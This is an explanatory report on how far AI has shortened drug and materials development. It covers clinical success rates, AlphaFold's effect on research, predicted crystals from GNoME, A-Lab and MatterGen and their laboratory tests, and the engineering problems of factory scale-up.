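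This explanation is plausible, and it fits the recovery since 2010, because genetics has made it easier to build good tests for some rare diseases. But the calculation shows only that a small fall in predictive validity *could* have cancelled the other gains. Nobody has measured how far validity fell across the industry. Measuring it properly would require giving patients many drugs that had failed the tests, and Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best. Stricter regulation and competition from generics must also explain part of the trend.

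If the explanation is right, an AI system trained on a poor test will mostly find compounds that do well on that test. Scannell told Lubroth that this "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". AI could do more good by helping to build tests that better reflect human disease, and Scannell thinks some companies are doing this. But a company that pays for a better test may not profit much from it, because once it publishes early trial results, its rivals can work on the same target without having paid for the test.

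### Has AI raised success rates?

So far AI seems to have improved success in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared drugs from small companies that used AI with drugs from similar companies that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the drugs in the AI group passed Phase 1, substantially more than in the other group. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare.

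Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier count. AI-discovered drugs succeeded 80–90% of the time in Phase 1 and about 40% of the time in Phase 2, close to the industry's usual rate. Only ten drugs had finished Phase 2, so the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

In Paul's benchmark, a lasting rise in Phase 1 success from 54% to 75% would save about $307 million per launch, or 17%, if later success rates stayed the same. Roland points out that if AI companies were just pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of those drugs should have failed in Phase 2, but they didn't.

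There are reasons to be cautious about Roland's results. The group of AI drugs is small because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify, and success rates across the industry didn't change. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. Such drugs may be more likely than average to succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. "Success" here also means moving to the next phase, so a well-funded company could raise its rate by continuing with drugs that another company would drop.

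Still, the pattern makes sense. Safety in Phase 1 depends a lot on the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules. Success in Phase 2 also depends on the target. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

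### Choosing better targets

Human genetics has the best record of predicting which drugs will succeed in the later phases. If people born with a variant of a gene are more likely to get a disease, that is evidence the gene helps cause it, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein (the drug's target) might treat it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined about 13,000 target-disease pairs that had reached human trials. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to launch, and in most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3.

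A company that switches to genetic targets may not raise its success rate 2.6-fold. Researchers found most of the genetic links only after the drug programmes had begun, so few companies had used them to choose a target. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the benefit of choosing targets this way in advance is still unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, partly addressed this question. They found that genetic evidence also predicted later successes when it came from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene.

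A genetic link also doesn't guarantee a drug. Of 19 genes with Mendelian links to type 2 diabetes, four were targets of launched drugs. Before 2020, broader genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to the disease, but only one launched drug target had support from those surveys alone. Drug developers could still use genetic evidence much more, since fewer than 5% of the pairings now in trials have genetic support.

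Companies can also improve by changing how they choose projects. AstraZeneca used to reward its research teams largely for the number of drug candidates they produced. After studying its failures, it began to ask five questions about each project, covering the target, the tissue the drug has to reach, safety, the patients and the commercial potential. It also cut the number of projects. Mene Pangalos, one of its research heads, said the company focused on quality, "not on the quantity or volume" (quoted in Roland and colleagues).

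In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that the share of its candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Paul's benchmark for the same stages is about 9%. AstraZeneca started well below that, so some of the improvement may have been a recovery from bad luck, but a nearly fivefold rise is hard to explain by luck alone. AI was not a major part of the change.

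### The case for faster discovery

The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in young biotech companies, argues that the industry's average costs are the wrong guide for a small company. Small companies often pay for discovery and early trials, then sell the drug to a large company that pays for Phase 3. Work before human trials is 7% of the direct cost of a successful drug, but about 30% of what a small company spends up to the end of Phase 2. Faster discovery could therefore help a small company significantly and attract more investment.

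This argument works well for investors' returns but less well for new medicines. A small company makes most of its money when its drug succeeds in Phase 2, so it too gains a lot from fewer failures. The newsletter's best examples of progress are genetic evidence and biologics (drugs produced in living cells, such as antibodies), and its case for both rests on their higher success rates rather than their speed. The advantage of biologics may be shrinking, since Roland and colleagues report that early clinical success rates for antibodies and conventional drugs have converged.

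Speed can also do harm. A company with too few late-stage drugs may rush weak candidates through Phases 1 and 2. Its success rates look good for a few years, until the drugs fail in Phase 3, where failures cost the most.

The statisticians Dennis Lendrem and Clare Lendrem described another problem, which they call the development speed paradox. Companies often shorten projects by doing tasks at the same time instead of in order. Suppose a team can handle one molecule at a time. A one-year test rejects nine molecules in ten, and the survivors need another year of work. If the team does the test first, it takes an average of 11 years to finish its first successful drug. If doing both jobs at once takes 1.6 years, a successful molecule is ready almost five months sooner. But the team also spends 1.6 years on every failure, so the first success takes an average of 16 years.

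The paradox gets weaker if the team can work on many molecules at once, or if fewer of them fail. If the test rejected only half the molecules, the team would take an average of 3 years doing the two jobs in order and 3.2 years doing them at the same time. If only a quarter failed, doing both jobs at the same time would be faster.

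## Why have AlphaFold's protein structures not visibly shortened drug development?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what it does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape is hard. They usually grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that measuring one structure takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more. In about 50 years, researchers had measured about 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

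AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In a blind test in 2020 it scored almost 90 out of 100, about the level the judges treat as equal to a measurement. Until 2016, the winners had rarely scored above 40. In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it expanded the collection to more than 200 million. Work that used to take months or years now took almost no time, but nobody has yet shown that drugs reach patients sooner as a result.

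### Where a structure enters a drug project

A structure can help biologists understand what a possible target does. It also lets chemists use software to guess which molecules will fit the target before testing any, and shows them where to change a promising molecule so that it fits better. Hill and Stein give the example of saquinavir, an HIV drug. In 1989, researchers published the structure of an enzyme that the virus needs, and chemists used the shape of its binding site to design molecules that block it. The FDA approved saquinavir in 1995, unusually quickly, because regulators were hurrying to get treatments to people with AIDS.

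Most of this help comes during discovery, which takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years in the benchmark from Paul's team. If a project had to wait a full year for a structure before discovery could begin, an instant prediction would cut the total from 14.5 years to 13.5, a speedup of 1.07 times.

### Structure was seldom the slow step

Even that year is probably an overestimate. In Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, the chemist Derek Lowe argues that a drug project very rarely has to wait for a structure. Chemists run their projects on assays, in which they add compounds to the pure protein or to living cells and measure what happens. The results show whether the compounds work and whether new versions are better than old ones. A structure might suggest what to make next, but the team can carry on without it, so the structure has what project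 planners call float.

Lowe adds that researchers can't tell from a structure how the body will break a compound down or whether the compound is toxic. Drugs fail in trials mainly because the target was wrong or the drug did something nobody expected, and a structure doesn't help with either problem.

Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to be biologically active, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. If finding a molecule that binds were the main difficulty, there should be far more drugs.

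Lowe wrote from experience and gave no data on how long projects wait. The argument also covers only projects that companies chose to start. A company might never have considered a protein with no known structure, and that delay wouldn't appear in any project's schedule.

### Many important targets already had structures

AlphaFold's predictions add little for a protein whose structure scientists have already measured. Hill and Stein looked at about 550,000 of the best-studied proteins, from humans and many other species. Only 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold, but those 8% attracted most of the drug research. On average, chemists had run more than 60 times as many tests of possible drugs on a protein with a measured structure as on one without.

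Many companies also work on the same targets. Shaywitz reports an analysis by Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, in which about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs in development. Teams working on such familiar proteins probably had little use for a predicted structure.

This explains why existing projects didn't speed up much, but not why companies haven't moved to new targets. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. They attribute the crowding more to habit than to a lack of other good targets.

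### A predicted shape can miss the details

Chemists often use docking software to choose which molecules to test. The software tries to fit each molecule into a pocket on the protein and scores the fit. Small errors in the pocket's structure can ruin the result. AlphaFold 2 usually gets the protein's backbone right, but it's less reliable on the side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out into the pocket. It also tends to predict the protein's shape with nothing bound to it, and many proteins change shape when a drug binds. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

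One kind of test checks whether software can put a molecule back in its known position in a protein. The review *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* gives success rates of about 20% with AlphaFold 2 structures and about 40% with measured ones, so the software failed more often than not even with a measured structure.

Sometimes the structure makes no difference because docking is too inaccurate. *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* describes a test of whether docking could match 218 antibacterial compounds to the bacterial proteins they act on. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, docking scored 0.48 with AlphaFold structures and 0.46 with measured ones.

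Predicted structures have done better in some searches for new molecules. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reports a search for drugs that activate TAAR1, a possible target for psychiatric drugs. The team tested molecules picked with AlphaFold models, and 60% were active, more than twice the rate with an older type of model based on the structure of a related protein. One of the best molecules had antipsychotic-like effects in rodents. *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists* describes a later search by another team, which used a measured structure and much the same software. It reports a substantially lower hit rate than the AlphaFold search, with molecules that bound about as strongly.

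Other searches found less. In *Combining AlphaFold with Focused Virtual Library Design*, chemists used AlphaFold models of two related proteins to make 18 compounds. One compound clearly inhibited the first protein, and three bound moderately well to the second. These hit rates are still comparable to those of ordinary large-scale screening, which are often below 5%.

The TAAR1 team generated many structures with AlphaFold and kept those that best separated molecules already known to act on TAAR1 from decoys. A protein that nobody has studied has no known molecules to check against, so this method is hardest to use where a predicted structure adds the most. *Improving AlphaFold2 Performance in Virtual Screens Targeting GPCRs* (Mitjavila-Domènech, Díaz-Holguín and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by hiding some of AlphaFold's input for the binding site, which makes it produce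 a wider range of possible pockets.

### What researchers did with the new structures

Hill and Stein used the release as a natural experiment. The predictions added much more information about proteins without a measured structure than about proteins that already had one. Work on the two groups had followed similar trends before the release, so if AlphaFold affected research, work on the first group should have grown faster than work on the second after 2021.

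| Outcome, 2017 to 2024 | Change for previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones |
|---|---|
| Papers on basic biology, average after the release | up 16–25% |
| Papers on basic biology, 2024 alone | up 35–40% |
| Tests of possible drugs against the protein | no clear change |

The rise in basic research was smaller, between 7% and 17%, when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar one had a measured structure. In one example, AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein led biologists to suspect that the protein helps sperm recognise an egg, and they confirmed this in the laboratory. The lack of structures therefore seems to have been a bottleneck for basic biology.

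The result for drug research is less certain because its margin of error is wide and the data, which come mainly from published papers and patents, miss most of what companies do in private. But testing compounds against a target is one of the first steps in a drug project, and three years should have been long enough for some change to show. Hill and Stein suspect that the basic research has to come first. A company needs to know what a protein does and whether it contributes to a disease before it spends money on finding a drug for it, and a structure alone doesn't provide that information.

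The Innovation Growth Lab published a more favourable analysis, which Google DeepMind supported but did not control. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, traced the papers, patents and clinical articles that cite AlphaFold 2, directly or through other papers, and compared them with other work in structural biology. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more measured structures and published 2.5% more papers. Their work was 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent.

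Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as others to be cited in clinical articles, but these citations don't necessarily show progress towards patients. Researchers who used AlphaFold were no more likely than others to have their work cited in clinical articles, and a clinical article can be an observational study that has nothing to do with a new drug. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out that better-resourced researchers were more likely to take up AlphaFold.

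That could explain why their results look so different from those of Hill and Stein, who found that the total number of measured structures hardly changed after 2021. If AlphaFold had made its many users almost 50% more productive, the total should have gone up, unless everyone else slowed down. More likely, busy laboratories adopted AlphaFold early.

Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold has led to more novel experiments. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson link it to more unusual structures. Mohnen and a co-author found that the number of proteins measured for the first time did not rise, and that structures from new protein families became less common. Experimenters instead measured more proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules. That may suit drug designers well, because AlphaFold 2 tends to miss those details.

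None of these studies measured how long a drug project takes. They show what researchers focused on, which is only indirect evidence about speed.

### Models that predict binding

AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind in 2021, has since built IsoDDE, which also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), IsoDDE put the molecule in the right place about half the time on the hardest cases, those least like its training data, while AlphaFold 3 did so about a quarter of the time. These figures come from Isomorphic's own technical report, and the gap was smaller on more familiar structures.

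Better predictions of binding directly address the missing details, and they could cut the number of compounds chemists have to make and test. They don't help much with Lowe's other objection, that the target itself may be wrong.

Isomorphic's own schedule has slipped. In January 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025). A year later, Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) gave the new target as the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases. It said its first drugs were still heading "towards clinical trials", but did not name the first candidate or give a date for the first dose.

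The delay does not show that the technology has failed. In Paul's benchmark, a project takes 5.5 years from choosing a target to the first human dose, so a company that picked a target when it opened in 2021 would start its first trial in 2026 or 2027. Isomorphic also had to build its models in that time. But a first trial in 2027 would be no faster than the old average, and Insilico took only about 2.4 years with rentosertib. A 2027 trial would also fall far short of Isomorphic's aim, as Gulf News reported it, of cutting drug discovery from a decade to "weeks or months".

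### When an effect on approvals could appear

The simplest explanation is that not enough time has passed. The table shows when a drug would be approved if its developers had chosen a target on the day DeepMind released the first structures, in July 2021. One calculation uses Paul's figure of 8 years for trials and review, and the other uses IQVIA's more recent figure of 10.

| Pace of the project | First human dose | Approval after 8 more years | Approval after 10 more years |
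|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | early 2027 | early 2035 | early 2037 |
| Discovery takes no time | mid-2022 | mid-2030 | mid-2032 |

Even if AlphaFold had made all of drug discovery instant, the first approval would still be more than three years away. The lack of approved drugs by late 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of whether AlphaFold works. Early drug testing comes years before approval, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for the absence of change there.

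The first place to look for a saving is the time from choosing a target to the first human dose. This usually takes 5.5 years, and by 2029 projects that began in 2022 will have had longer than that. If companies' pooled records then show that projects on previously unsolved proteins are two years shorter than before AlphaFold, while projects on proteins with older measured structures have hardly changed, that would be good evidence that the predictions saved time. The comparison matters because other improvements, such as better laboratory robots, could shorten both groups of projects.

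The earliest we could tell whether development as a whole has become faster is about the end of 2033. One quick approval before then would prove little, since saquinavir was approved only six years after its target's structure was published. In Paul's benchmark, about 4 projects in 100 end in an approved drug. If 2 in every 100 projects that began in 2022, half the expected successes, have won approval by the end of 2033, and success rates haven't changed, the typical successful project will have taken less than 12 years instead of 13.5. Some of that saving could come from the FDA's decision to ask for one large trial instead of two, so researchers would again need to compare the two groups of proteins before attributing the saving to AlphaFold.

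## How far is a predicted material from a material on the market?

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist in living things. AI systems for materials propose crystals that may never have existed, so a chemist has to make each one before anyone can test it. (A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, as in most metals and ceramics.) Since 2023 these systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of new compounds. Laboratories have tried to make very few of them, and many of the ones they made turned out to be known already.

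### How a computer decides that a crystal is stable

Most of these systems look for stable compounds, whose atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by splitting up into a mix of other compounds. The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate quantum calculation, or from a faster machine-learning model trained on its results. The number that matters is

margin = energy of the compound − lowest energy of any mix of other compounds with the same atoms

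and a compound counts as stable if its margin is zero or negative.

Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, AB₃ with an energy of −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom and A₃B with −200. A mix with equal numbers of atoms from each compound contains as much A as B and has an average energy of −300. A database would list a proposed compound AB as stable if its energy were −330, which is 30 meV per atom lower than the mix, but not if it were −290. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest energies the convex hull, and say a stable compound lies "on the hull".

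Whether AB is judged stable depends on which competing compounds people have thought of. If someone later finds another compound of A and B with a very low energy, AB may no longer be on the hull. The judgment also depends on the details of the calculation. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 proposed compounds that appear in more than one large database. Of these, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

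### Why a stable crystal can be impossible to make

The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic compounds in hot furnaces. At high temperatures the quantity to compare is

free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

In a database crystal, each element has its own positions. If two similar elements instead share the same positions at random, the atoms can be arranged in more ways, which raises the entropy. For a half-and-half mix at 1,000 °C, this lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per shared position, which can outweigh a predicted margin of 10 or 20 meV per atom. The chemist then gets a disordered compound instead of the predicted one. Such disorder occurs in about half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large record of crystals that people have made.

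The hull can also leave out compounds that are easy to find. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that the Materials Project, a public database, lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull. Cristobalite, a very common form, isn't among them.

Reactions can also get stuck. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it doesn't turn into graphite because the carbon atoms can't easily rearrange. In a furnace, the starting powders often form an intermediate compound first. If turning that compound into the target would release little energy, the reaction may stall there. Even when a good route exists, someone has to find the right ingredients and heating schedule, because a stability calculation doesn't provide them.

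### GNoME's 381,000 compounds

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searched for stable crystals on a much larger scale than before. It swapped elements in known crystals to produce more than a billion candidates, and a neural network picked the most promising. Calculations using density functional theory then checked whether those picks were stable, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of picks that passed rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

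GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the compounds in the Materials Project. When the structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 new compounds remained on the convex hull, bringing the total on the hull to 421,000. A later release contained 554,054 entries because Google DeepMind had begun including compounds slightly above the hull, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026).

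Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures, about 0.2% of the total. That percentage isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest, but the 736 structures show that GNoME can identify some compounds that chemists can make.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experienced materials chemists, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* that a proposed material should be credible, new and useful, and found "scant evidence" of GNoME compounds that were all three. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. GNoME's version usually had lower symmetry, because it gave separate positions to elements that would share them in a real crystal. One entry put terbium and samarium in separate positions, though the two metals have the same charge and almost the same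 size.

Cheetham and Seshadri also found that about 42,000 entries, or 11% of the database, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and technetium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so nobody will make products from actinium compounds.

Ten entries is a small sample, but figures for the whole database support the complaint about symmetry. One symmetry type makes up about 8% of known crystals but only 1.6% of GNoME's. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to select the GNoME compounds most likely to be makeable. Among those with four elements, 81% contained at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. The more metals a crystal contains, the more likely two of them are to mix.

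### A-Lab and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the same day as the GNoME paper, describes A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley. Robots mixed powders, heated them in four furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and another program proposed new recipes when the first ones failed. After 17 days, the team claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

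Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered crystals A-Lab was trying to make. They were misidentified partly because the software looked for evidence of the target without properly ruling out known compounds that could produce the same X-ray pattern.

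In a correction published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues said that by "new" they had meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They reduced the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four others inconclusive, and stated explicitly that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of robot laboratories, still gives the old figure of 41 out of 58.

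A-Lab's results are therefore more useful for judging how hard predicted compounds are to make than how many are new. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced the target. Slow reactions caused 11 of its 17 failures to make a compound. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes stalled at intermediates from which the final step would release only 8 meV per atom. The software found a route through a different intermediate, from which the final step would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The team found no clear link between a compound's calculated stability and whether A-Lab made it.

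Even a fast robot laboratory makes materials far more slowly than GNoME predicts them. At its pace of 57 targets in 17 days, A-Lab would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's compounds. More robots would help, and so would a better way of choosing which compounds to make.

### Designing crystals to order

*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft system that works more like an image generator. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal. Users can ask for a property, such as strong magnetism or resistance to compression.

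To test MatterGen, the team asked it for crystals with four different levels of resistance to compression, and it generated 8,192 candidates for each level. Software filters reduced these to 75, and experts chose four to make. One of the four, a disordered oxide of tantalum and chromium, worked. Its target resistance was 200 gigapascals, and the team measured an average of 158 and a maximum of 169.

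*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that this oxide was essentially a compound chemists had reported in 1971. The 1971 compound was in the data MatterGen's developers had used to check for novelty, but the check missed it. Although the exact proportions in MatterGen's prediction had never been reported, the X-ray data suggest that the sample was closer to the 1971 compound than to the predicted one. The 1971 compound also resists compression better, at 181 GPa.

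MatterGen may still be able to find new materials, despite one bad example. It generated more than 2,000 structures that chemists had already made but that were missing from its training data, so many of its proposals are realistic. Proposing something both realistic and new is harder. *Crys-JEPA* (2026), a study of several such generators, found very little overlap between the realistic structures and the new ones.

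### Predicting whether a compound can be made

Some researchers now train models to predict directly whether a compound can be synthesized. Prein's team, from the French company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, trained theirs on about 49,000 compositions that chemists had made and 129,000 that they apparently hadn't. The usual rule accepts any compound within 50 meV of the hull. Chemists had made 53% of the compounds this rule accepted and 76% of those the new model accepted. Both methods accepted about 80% of the compounds that chemists had made.

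These figures are hard to interpret, because a compound that nobody has made may still be easy to make, and a model might score well just by learning which elements chemists like to work with. The laboratory results are more useful. The team used the model to search 4.4 million proposed crystals, filtered the results further, and tried to make 24 of them in an experiment that took three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and couldn't be measured. Of the other 16, seven contained the intended crystal.

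But six of the seven were already known. The Materials Project had wrongly listed some of them as purely theoretical. The new one, a form of an yttrium manganese iron oxide, made up only 3.3% of its sample.

### Thirty-four compounds in an arc furnace

The most careful recent test is a November 2026 study by Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida. They chose 34 proposed three-element compounds from the large databases, all on or near a hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and reheated some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C. They counted a compound as a success only if it formed an ordered crystal.

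Eight succeeded. Three of those were already in the literature, and three were completely new. Of the other two, one had a composition that chemists had listed in 1974 without a structure, and one was closely related to a known compound. Among the failures, eleven formed disordered mixtures and eleven separated into several compounds, most of them known. The team could not identify what had formed in the last four. In three of the disordered samples, X-rays couldn't show whether the atoms were ordered, so the true number of successes could be slightly higher.

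The Florida team also describes earlier tests. Gautier's group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all of them new. Narayan's group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none.

| Test | Compounds tried | Made, by the team's count | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | 0 |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1 | 0 |
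| Altrove and Munich | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Florida | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The last column uses the critics' verdicts for A-Lab and MatterGen. The teams also had different standards for what counts as making a compound, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

Gautier's group did best, probably because it chose its targets most carefully. It worked in a single family of compounds whose chemistry was well understood, and picked ones that were stable by a wide margin. Its pure products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the Florida successes. This fits the argument in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) that AI needs to be combined with chemical knowledge because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

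Some of that care can be automated. The Florida team found three quick checks that separated its successes from most of its failures. A model using only the chemical formula had to predict a low chance of disorder, the compound had to lie below the hull in one particular database, and a simulation had to show that the crystal wouldn't distort into something else. Eight of the 11 compounds that passed all three checks formed, and none of the other 23 did.

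With these checks, the team would have needed about 1.4 attempts per success instead of more than four, so the same furnace would have produced three times as many compounds. However, the team found the checks after seeing the results, so the checks may work less well on new compounds.

Even the three new compounds are far from being products. Platinum makes up half the atoms in one and five sevenths in each of the other two, which would make them very expensive to use in bulk. The team chose its targets partly because it had the ingredients on hand, and didn't select these three for any particular use.

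### From compound to product

The National Science and Technology Council's estimate of 10 to 20 years covers the time from initial research to first use. Studies that measure to a later stage find longer times. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found that energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use.

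The starting point matters just as much. Lithium cobalt oxide was the positive electrode in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries.

| Step | Date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists describe the compound and its structure | 1958 | |
| John Goodenough's group at Oxford shows that it works as a battery electrode | 1980 | 22 |
| Akira Yoshino builds a prototype that pairs it with a carbon electrode | 1985 | 5 |
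| Sony sells the first lithium-ion battery | 1991 | 6 |
| The batteries reach wide use | late 1990s | about 7 |

The material reached the market 11 years after Goodenough's discovery and 33 years after the first description of the compound. The council's figure of more than 20 years runs from the mid-1970s, when researchers were working on lithium batteries with a different electrode, to wide use.

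A stability prediction would have saved no time after 1958, because the compound already existed. A tool that predicted how well compounds work in batteries could have shortened the 22-year gap, the longest in the table. If it had eliminated the gap, the 33 years would have become 11. That is a generous estimate, since few people in 1958 were looking for a rechargeable lithium battery. The 11 years after 1980 went into designing a safe battery and learning to manufacture it, and a better list of crystals would have barely shortened them.

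AI systems can now do this kind of search. GNoME added 15 stable candidates to the nine already known in a family of lithium manganese oxides that might replace lithium cobalt oxide. It also found 528 compounds that might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid-state batteries. Researchers still have to make and test these promising candidates.

### Has faster prediction led to more products?

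In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a working paper, now well known, about a large company that had given its materials scientists an AI tool. The paper claimed large increases in new materials, patents and product prototypes. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. The paper's figures still appear in older articles about AI and research, but they can't be used as evidence.

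Without it, there is good evidence that AI proposes stable crystals much faster than older methods, and some evidence that laboratories can make a minority of them. There is no good evidence yet that AI has brought more materials to market, or brought any there sooner. Benjamin Jones compares GNoME to someone labelling the closed doors in a corridor. Researchers have a better idea of which doors to open, but they still have to open them and do a lot of work after that.

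It is also too early to expect products from GNoME, which appeared in November 2023. By the council's estimate, a compound that chemists began developing then would first be used between 2033 and 2043.

Chemists could find a useful new material sooner among compounds they already know how to make. Cheetham and Seshadri found in earlier work that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring known compounds, such as lithium cobalt oxide. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database has about 200,000 entries, and nobody has tested most of them for most possible uses. An AI system that searched those entries for overlooked properties could skip checking whether a compound can exist, and in many cases the recipe would already be published.

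## Why does a process that works in the laboratory take years to work in a factory?

A published recipe usually makes a few grams, but a factory needs tonnes, and a larger copy of the laboratory equipment doesn't behave the same way. Engineers learn how it differs by building and running larger equipment, which can take months or years each time.

### What changes when a vessel gets bigger

Suppose a company grows yeast in a 10-litre vessel and wants to move to one of the same shape that is ten times as tall and wide. The volume grows a thousandfold, to 10,000 litres, but the surface grows only a hundredfold. The yeast gives off 1,000 times as much heat, so each square metre of wall has to carry away ten times as much as before.

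heat removed per litre = constant × (surface / volume) × (temperature of the contents − temperature of the cooling water)

A yeast fermentation vessel ten times as tall and wide as a laboratory one has a tenth as much wall area per litre, so at the same temperature difference each litre loses heat a tenth as fast. If cooling water at 27 °C kept the small vessel at 30 °C, the large one would need water at 0 °C. Engineers can add cooling coils inside the vessel or feed the yeast more slowly so that it produces less heat, but slower feeding also means less product per day.

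Mixing also gets slower in larger tanks. Industrial fermenters hold tens to hundreds of cubic metres and take tens to hundreds of seconds to mix, according to *Changes in Oxygen Availability during Glucose-Limited Chemostat Cultivations of Penicillium chrysogenum*. Water in contact with air holds about 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre. If a dense culture uses 1 milligram per litre every second, cells that drift away from the air bubbles run out of oxygen in about eight seconds. Cells in a large tank therefore keep moving between oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor zones, which often reduces their output.

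Scale-up doesn't always go badly. *Scaling-up Fermentation of Pichia pastoris to demonstration-scale using new methanol-feeding strategy* describes a team that raised the pressure to dissolve more oxygen as it took a yeast process from 10 litres to 100 and then 1,000. At 100 litres, the yeast made only slightly less enzyme than at 10.

Ingredients also change, because laboratories usually buy purified ones while factories buy what is cheap by the tonne. Companies make citric acid with a mould, for example, and traces of manganese in its food can sharply reduce output. *Eliminating manganese sensitivity and boosting citric acid production in Aspergillus niger* (2026) describes a mould altered to solve this problem and tested in a 150-litre fermenter.

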